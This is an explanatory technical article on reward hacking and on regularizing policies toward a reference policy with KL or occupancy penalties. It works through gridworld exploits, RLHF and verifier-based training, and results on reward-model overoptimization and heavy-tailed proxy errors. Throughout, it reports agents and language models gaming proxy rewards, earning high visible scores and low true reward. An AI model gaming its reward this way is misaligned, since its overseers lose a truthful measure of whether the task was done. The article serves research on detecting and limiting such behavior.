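# Regularizing policies toward reference behavior to limit exploitation of proxy rewards

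## Proxy rewards, reference policies and the idea of staying close

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The designers define a reward, a number that scores what the agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behavior to collect more of it. This works as intended only if the reward tracks what the designers care about, and for most complex tasks nobody knows how to specify such a reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and many other things that are hard to measure.

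The true reward, the objective designers care about, is usually not available during training. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, a hand-written formula or learned model that stands in for it. Strongly optimizing a proxy can lead to an exploit, which is behavior that earns high proxy reward but low true reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. One family of defences keeps the agent close to a reference policy, a known behavior that already performs acceptably, by penalizing the agent more the further it departs from that policy. This penalty is a form of regularization. Many papers call the reference policy the "base policy".

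### A robot among tomato plants

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that has to keep tomato plants watered. The robot moves one cell left, right, up or down at each step, for up to 100 steps, on a board of at most ten by ten cells. It waters plants by walking over them, and at every step each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the robot. One cell holds a bucket, and if the robot steps there, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered while the real plants go on drying. Standing there earns the highest possible reward. To measure the damage, Leike and colleagues added a second score, hidden from the robot, that counts the plants that are actually watered.

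Laidlaw and colleagues rebuilt the garden, replacing the bucket with a sprinkler at the end of a narrow hallway. A robot standing in the sprinkler collects high proxy reward and no true reward. They trained a reference policy on the true reward, then gave it a 10 percent chance of making a random move to leave room for improvement. The reference policy earned a true reward of 5.86, while an agent that optimized the proxy without regularization earned 2.35. Training directly on the true reward, which designers normally cannot do, gave 8.54.

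Leike and colleagues themselves question whether this is fair to the robot, asking how an agent should know that the bucket is a defect and not an ingenious device that waters every plant at once. The proxy reward doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the information has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is a reference policy under which the robot spends its time among the plants.

The same problem occurs in modern systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and tested language models that had no training on the task. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini collected 13.26 in visible reward and 3.41 in hidden reward. The prompts described the board and the available moves but not the goal, so part of that gap could be due to the model not knowing what it was meant to do. A check in a boat-racing gridworld suggests that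 this is only a partial explanation. Stating the goal raised the hidden score of one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from −9.06 to 21.96, but a sister model reached 48.42 without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on gridworlds from the same suite and found that optimizing the visible reward widened the gap between visible and hidden reward.

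### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. A state s is the situation at one step, here the robot's position and the condition of each plant. An action a is one of the four moves. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state, written π(a | s). After each action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that the agent cannot change. Plants dry at the same rate whatever the robot does, though its route determines which of them it waters again.

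A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead carries the weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the value in the sprinkler experiment, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The return of a policy π under a reward R is the expected discounted total:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one, so a robot that receives a reward of 5 at every step has a return of 5. Some papers leave the factor out, which only changes the scale of the return. Every policy has two returns, one under the true reward and one under the proxy.

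There is a second way to compute the return, and much of the theory rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × probability that sₜ = s and aₜ = a

The expected reward at step t is a sum over all state-action pairs, each pair's reward multiplied by the probability of that pair at that step. Weight each step by (1 − γ)γᵗ, add up the steps and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. What multiplies R(s, a) is then exactly μ(s, a), so

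J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

Return is the average reward, weighted by occupancy. For example, in a simplified garden with invented numbers, the robot can be in one of three conditions: among mostly watered plants (proxy and true reward both 8), among mostly dry plants (both 4), or in the sprinkler (proxy 10, true reward 0).

| Policy | Time among watered plants | Time among dry plants | Time in sprinkler | Proxy return | True return |
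|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 6.46 | 6.36 |
| Diligent | 95% | 5% | 0% | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Exploit | 5% | 5% | 90% | 9.60 | 0.60 |

The rewards are the same in every row, and only the division of time changes. This change alone makes the exploit rank first by the proxy and last by the true reward.

### Where a proxy can be trusted

The proxy overstates the reward for being in the sprinkler by 10 points in every row of the table. This error adds only 0.1 to the return under the reference policy, because the robot is there 1 percent of the time, but it adds 9 under the exploit.

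All the defenses start from the observation that people build or learn a proxy with some range of behavior in view, and that the proxy is roughly right within that range but can be arbitrarily wrong outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define "roughly right" as correlated with the true reward, give an example from a traffic simulator. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people drive. Optimizing it produced automated cars that stopped on the highway on-ramp and stayed there, which sped up traffic on the highway but kept the cars behind them from ever reaching their destinations.

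Learned rewards have the same weakness, since a model fitted to examples is reliable mainly near those examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimization moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with exams, where grades correlate with knowledge until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

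### Why a better proxy is not enough

Repairing the proxy until no exploit remains is the obvious remedy but a demanding one, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and any amount of optimization is safe.

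Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

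That proviso matters because the proxy can fail if the robot is allowed to act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores higher on the proxy than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, an unhackable proxy must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, and so is in effect the same reward, unless one of the two rewards is trivial and rates all policies the same.

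The proof uses the fact that return is a weighted sum of occupancies. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and each reward has one direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The set of all randomized policies fills a solid region, so such a step is always possible from a point inside it. Restricting the set to policies that already score well on the proxy does not rule out such steps, because those policies also fill a solid region.

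Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is strict, arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even policies that no training run would reach, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. They still conclude that designers who optimize a reward must limit the set of policies or the amount of optimization.

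The theorem also applies to the policies near a reference policy that gives every action some probability, as a language model does, because they too fill a solid region, though a small one. Some small steps within that region raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Staying close to the reference policy can therefore limit how much true reward an agent loses, but it cannot make a proxy unhackable.

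The defences act at different points. A penalty on action-level divergence acts on the agent's choices in each state, while occupancy regularization acts on the states or state-action pairs the agent visits. A reward-model ensemble acts on the reward estimate, by treating disagreement among separately trained models as a warning. Early stopping limits the amount of optimization and is meant to end training before the true reward starts to fall.

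### Measuring closeness

To penalize a departure from the reference policy one has to measure it. Let P be the agent's probabilities over some set of outcomes and Q the reference policy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two, taken over the agent's behavior:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

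χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. They are infinite if the agent does something that has zero probability under the reference policy.

In an example with two outcomes, "in the sprinkler" and "elsewhere", the reference policy is in the sprinkler 1 percent of the time and the agent 10 percent.

- KL = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats
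- χ² = 0.10²/0.01 + 0.90²/0.99 − 1 = 1 + 0.818 − 1 = 0.818

Now make the sprinkler a hundred times rarer under the reference policy, 0.01 percent, and leave the agent at 10 percent.

- KL = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.0001) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.9999) = 0.691 − 0.095 = 0.596 nats
- χ² = 0.10²/0.0001 + 0.90²/0.9999 − 1 = 100 + 0.810 − 1 = 99.8

KL grows about fourfold and χ² more than a hundredfold. Both are sensitive to behavior that is rare under the reference policy, but χ² is far more so. KL also depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping agent and reference in the first example gives 0.071 nats, half the earlier figure.

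These formulas apply to any pair of distributions, so one still has to choose which distributions to compare. Action-level KL compares the two policies' choices in a single state and averages over the states the agent visits. Total KL compares whole trajectories and equals the expected sum of the action-level KL over all steps. Occupancy regularization compares the two occupancy measures. These three measures can give different results, because a robot's individual moves can differ only slightly from the reference policy's and still lead it to spend its time somewhere quite different.

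### Human feedback and checked answers

In language models the reference policy is usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Two kinds of training matter most here.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The most common safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

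Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the term. Its checker for mathematics problems compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward is also a proxy, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a lucky guess or a fabricated argument that ends in the right answer receives the full reward.

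The terms from the tomato garden example also apply to RLHF, with one change. In the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. The episode ends after that action, usually with no discounting, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A model that holds a long conversation or works through a task with software tools is more like the robot, since each action changes the situation it faces next.

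## How a KL penalty toward a reference policy works

A KL penalty is easiest to follow in a language model whose whole answer counts as one action. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) the reference policy's probability of the same answer, and r(x, y) the proxy reward. Training then maximizes

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The penalty coefficient β sets how much the proxy reward must rise to justify moving further from the reference. At β = 2, moving one nat further improves the penalized objective only if it raises the proxy reward by more than 2 points.

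*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this objective to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The penalty was meant to keep the model's output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In some experiments, labelers judged only the style of a story's continuation, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

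Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue this would be bad even with a perfect reward, because the model would lose its variety and any usable measure of its uncertainty.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Both of its terms are averages over the agent's own answers, so they merge into one:

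E[ r − β ln(π/π₀) ] = −β E[ ln( π / (π₀ exp(r/β)) ) ]

The product π₀ exp(r/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z(x), gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective for a prompt becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the one best policy. To find it, take each answer's reference probability, multiply by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the results sum to one.

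Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it for KL costs in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Their interpretation distinguishes between a target π* that is wrong because the proxy is wrong and training that fails to reach the target.

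### Three responses

An example with invented numbers shows the first failure. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives an ordinary response with probability 0.899 (proxy reward 0, true reward 0), a good one with probability 0.100 (proxy 2, true 2), and an exploit with probability 0.001 (proxy 5, true −5).

At β = 2 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.718 and e²·⁵ = 12.18. The products are 0.899, 0.272 and 0.012, which sum to 1.183. Dividing by that sum gives the second row of the table, and the other rows follow in the same way.

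| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 76.0% | 23.0% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 50.3% | 41.4% | 8.3% | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.2% | 19.2% | 77.6% | 4.26 | −3.50 | 5.18 |

The true reward is the same at β = 2 and β = 1, and it peaks between them at about 0.50, near β = 1.25. When β is below about 0.87, the policy earns less true reward than the reference. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't tell that the true reward has started to fall.

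The relative odds of two responses explain why the turn is so sharp:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Under the reference policy, the exploit is a hundred times less likely than the good response, but it earns 3 more points of reward. The two become equally likely when exp(3/β) reaches 100, at β ≈ 0.65. This factor grows exponentially with 1/β, so lowering β soon offsets any fixed difference in starting probability.

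The exploit's probability also grows by the largest factor at every β. Even at β = 2 it grows tenfold, while the good response's probability little more than doubles. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to KL control in general on the grounds that the agent still maximizes a wrong proxy, only within a smaller region. In the example, the mild penalties help only because the exploit was rare to begin with.

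### A penalty and a cap

Designers can also set a KL budget of K nats and maximize the proxy reward among policies whose KL is at most K. If the budget is tight enough to affect the solution, that solution has the same form as π*, with β chosen so that the KL equals K. Varying the budget over this range therefore gives the same policies as varying β.

The two methods give different results when the reward is larger than the designers expected. If the exploit's proxy reward rises from 5 to 20 while β stays at 2, its probability rises from 1 percent to 95 percent, because the extra reward easily outweighs the penalty. Suppose the penalty is replaced with a cap on the KL divergence of 0.087 nats, which was the divergence of the β = 2 policy before the reward increased. The exploit's probability can then be at most 3.4 percent, however large its proxy reward.

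Ziegler and colleagues used a method between a fixed β and a hard cap on the KL. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when the KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2 percent. The target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. This method is looser than a cap because the KL can exceed the target for a while, and it also weakens the penalty whenever the KL is below the target.

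### Computing the penalty token by token

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so training estimates the KL from the answers the model actually produces. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio for the answer is therefore a sum, in which token t contributes

ln π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − ln π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

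A token with probability 0.5 under the agent and 0.1 under the reference incurs a penalty of β ln 5, or about 1.6β. A token that the agent makes less likely than the reference does adds a small amount to the reward, though the average penalty over the agent's behavior is never negative. In the usual setup, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives the reward model's score at the end of the answer and a penalty at each token. A robot likewise receives a penalty at each move. If each token counts as an action, the expected sum of the penalties is β times the total KL, which can become large over long tasks even when each term is small.

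The effect of the KL estimate depends on where it enters the computation. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting the log-ratio from the reward with adding it to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty only adds noise. This happens because the software treats the sampled answers as fixed, and since probabilities always sum to one, the changes in their logarithms cancel out on average.

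Many systems instead use the estimate ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability of the token divided by the agent's. This estimate has less random variation than the plain log-ratio. GRPO, a popular training algorithm for reasoning models, adds it to the loss. Its average value is the KL, but its average gradient is not the gradient of the KL for the whole answer. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying which estimate they used and whether they put it in the reward or the loss. The plain log-ratio in the loss led to unstable training at several values of β, and ρ − 1 − ln ρ in the reward led to collapse. The version with the correct gradient performed better than the biased ones on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Two projects that report the same β may therefore apply quite different penalties.

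### When training misses the target

Even with the right gradient, a trained model only approximates π*. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on a task with a known reward, where they could estimate the ideal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, their model still earned much less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL, but more training closed most of the gap.

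The problem may be worse at small β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 or 1, for which the ideal policy spreads its probability over all the valid answers. A neural network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can usually represent a policy that repeats a few valid answers. The paper predicts that training with a weak penalty will drift toward such a policy and lose the variety the penalty was meant to preserve. This prediction is qualitative, with no threshold for β.

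The gap between theory and training also affects exploits of automatic checkers. If a checker gives 1 point both to a correct answer and to a fabricated one, the formula for relative odds implies that an agent that reached π* would produce them in the same ratio as the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that practical training instead takes small gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL term. An update on one prompt therefore changes the behavior on others, which can either suppress reward hacking or amplify it. Two repairs to a checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

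Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, used a model of training without a KL term to work out when exploits are amplified. The share of exploits among accepted answers can grow if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones favors exploits even more. Once exploits are common, they contribute more to the gradient, which reinforces the trend. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell.

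They also proved that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts and the policy can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" among the accepted answers changes neither the verdicts nor the policy, so such a method makes the same update as before. An update that suppressed exploits before the swap therefore suppresses correct answers after it. This limit applies to a KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy moves without using any information about which accepted answers are right.

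### What a finite KL guarantees about one bad event

A limit on KL does give a guarantee about any single event that the designers fear. Let the event have probability p under the reference policy and q under the agent, and split the KL sum into the outcomes that belong to the event and those that don't. The first part equals q ln(q/p) plus q times the KL between the two policies' behavior within the event, and this extra term can't be negative. The second part works the same way with 1 − q and 1 − p. Dropping the extra terms leaves

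KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

For a given KL, the largest q that satisfies this inequality is the most probability the agent can give the event.

| KL (nats) | Event with reference probability one in a million | Event with reference probability one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 70% |

Making a one-in-a-million event certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. Because the required KL grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the highest probability it can reach within 1 nat only from 9.5 to 5.9 percent. An event with reference probability zero stays impossible at any finite KL, but language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero.

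In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. By the inequality, this is true for KL budgets of a few thousandths of a nat, but not for the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, unless the outcome is far rarer than one in a billion under the reference. Cohen and colleagues' comparison of KL with other measures is better supported. Total variation distance, for instance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.1 on it lets the agent give a 10 percent chance to any event, including one that the reference policy rules out.

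Some exploits are rare enough under the reference policy for the KL bound to suppress them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ran an automated search for token sequences that a reward model scores highly. The language model Llama 2-chat gave the best sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that copied Llama 2-chat 99 percent of the time and produced that sequence the other 1 percent would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, for almost no gain in average reward. A KL limit therefore strongly limits gibberish but only weakly limits unusual, plausible behavior. It also restricts only how often an event happens, not how much proxy reward the event brings, which matters when the proxy has heavy-tailed error.

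### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies.

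They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of best-of-n from the reference depends only on n. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for constants fitted separately to each method, the curves were

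best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the overoptimization that reduces it. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning the gain lasts longer, falling to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they went on to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

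Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can increase its KL through changes that affect neither reward, or exploit the proxy with a small, well-aimed change.

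Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL did not measurably improve. The penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, and they describe its effect on the gold score as similar to early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, as expected from the theory of π*, but the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward.

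Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO limited how far each new policy moved from the previous one, which slowed the drift from the reference. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall itself is well established. Before Gao's experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had found it with human judges, using summarization models trained at a range of KL penalties. As the penalty got weaker, people first preferred the new summaries and then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

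Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits direct alignment algorithms, which they did not test. These algorithms train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that they overoptimize too. Gao's curve fit how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

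Evidence on the value of the penalty is mixed. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) again likens the effect of its penalty to early stopping, though its method kept improving or held steady later in training, after others had peaked. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the reference policy with a general bonus for varied output. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, while training with the bonus overoptimized badly at 2.8 billion parameters, one of the model sizes tested. Tightening PPO's limit on each update did not prevent this, so that limit is not a dependable substitute for a reference policy.

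*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) challenges Gao's result more directly. Lowering β in stages gave a notably better trade-off between KL and gold reward than a fixed β, and periodically replacing the reference with the current policy did better still. If the gold score depended only on the distance from the original reference, neither change should have helped.

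Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reference policy chooses without regard to them. A standard inequality then says that for any positive number t, a policy K nats away can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 in true reward. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives

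gain ≤ σ √(2K)

The amount of preference data sets a second bound on the gain. With M comparisons, the gain is at most σ √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The smaller of the two bounds applies, so a useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second bound by 37 percent.

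Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with the square root of ln M, about as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so these tests avoid the difficulties of reaching π*.

The same inequality limits a loss of true reward to σ √(2K), but only if rewards are normally distributed. In the three-response example, they are not. The true reward has a standard deviation of 0.62 under the reference policy, so the formula gives a maximum loss of 2.0 at 5.18 nats, but the actual loss at β = 0.5 is 3.7. The exploit's true reward is more than eight standard deviations below the average, yet the exploit occurs once in a thousand responses under the reference policy, which would be all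 but impossible with a normal distribution.

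## Rare extreme rewards and the choice of divergence

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how much the error alone can raise the proxy. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a KL limit can be useless, because it does not limit how much proxy reward a rare event brings. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart.

### Why more extreme errors cost less

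Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for every t ≥ 1. The average error is then 1.5, and an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. Now suppose the agent copies the reference policy but raises the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1 percent. Those errors average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15. The relative odds among the extreme answers stay the same, so the KL divergence comes only from the change in how often they occur, and it is 0.15 nats.

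Raising the chance of an error above 1,000,000 to 0.001 percent adds the same 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence for the same changes if the error had an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e⁻ᵗ. The gain would then be about 10 points instead of 15.

| Threshold | Chance under reference | Chance under agent | KL (nats) | χ² | KL with exponential tail |
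|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 9.9 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10⁸ | 10.0 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ | 10.0 |

The KL divergence is roughly the agent's chance of the event times the logarithm of how many times rarer the event is under the reference. Each row divides the agent's chance by a thousand. With the t⁻³ tail, the logarithm grows slowly, so the product shrinks toward zero, but with the exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as the threshold, so the product stays near 10.

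The general proof follows the same steps. A heavy tail is one that eventually lies above e⁻ᵃᵗ for every positive number a. For any gain c, the agent can exceed the threshold t with probability c/t. The average error then rises by about c or more, and the KL is at most (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of exceeding t. Once t is large enough, ln(1/p) is less than a × t, so the KL is less than c × a. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL can be too, whatever the value of c.

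### What happens to the true reward

If a reward is light-tailed, meaning its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, a policy with a small enough KL divergence from the reference policy cannot have a much higher average reward. For a given KL, the exponential reweighting that produces π* raises the average the most. With a light tail, a mild enough reweighting gives a finite average, which approaches the reference policy's average as the KL goes to zero.

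Together, the two results imply catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that optimization brings no benefit. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL, while their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This need not be harmful, because a tiny KL also prevents a large fall in true reward when losses are light-tailed. If losses were heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the first argument would apply to them too, and a tiny KL would allow a large average loss.

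Kwa and colleagues extended the result to language models that choose one token at a time. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. They could therefore reweight whole answers by their reward and then work out the token probabilities that produce answers with exactly those weights.

The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to its ordinary value as the threshold rises. When the sum of the true reward and the error is very large, the most likely explanation is a very large error and an ordinary true reward.

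### Light tails are not enough

A further theorem shows that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

This follows from the formula for π*, whose factor exp(proxy reward/β) equals exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β). Because true reward and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward. The agent therefore gains as much true reward as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β, but with a larger KL divergence. If true reward is normally distributed with variance σ², its average rises by σ²/β, so halving β doubles the gain, and the average keeps rising as β falls.

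Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment did find a peak. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors of real reward models depend on the true reward. Such errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normally distributed error with variance 4. Nearly all answers with extreme proxy scores then come from that mediocre range, because very large errors are more common than equally large true rewards.

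Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, on mathematics and programming tasks. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n sampling first favors correct answers because of their higher average, then wrong ones because of their wider spread. The turn comes at roughly

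n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If correct answers score 3 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2 respectively, the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one at about n = 90, or a KL divergence of 3.5 nats. This happens without heavy tails. Showing that a reward model has light tails therefore rules out the exploits that need the least KL divergence, but not overoptimization.

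### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The automated search described earlier raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24.

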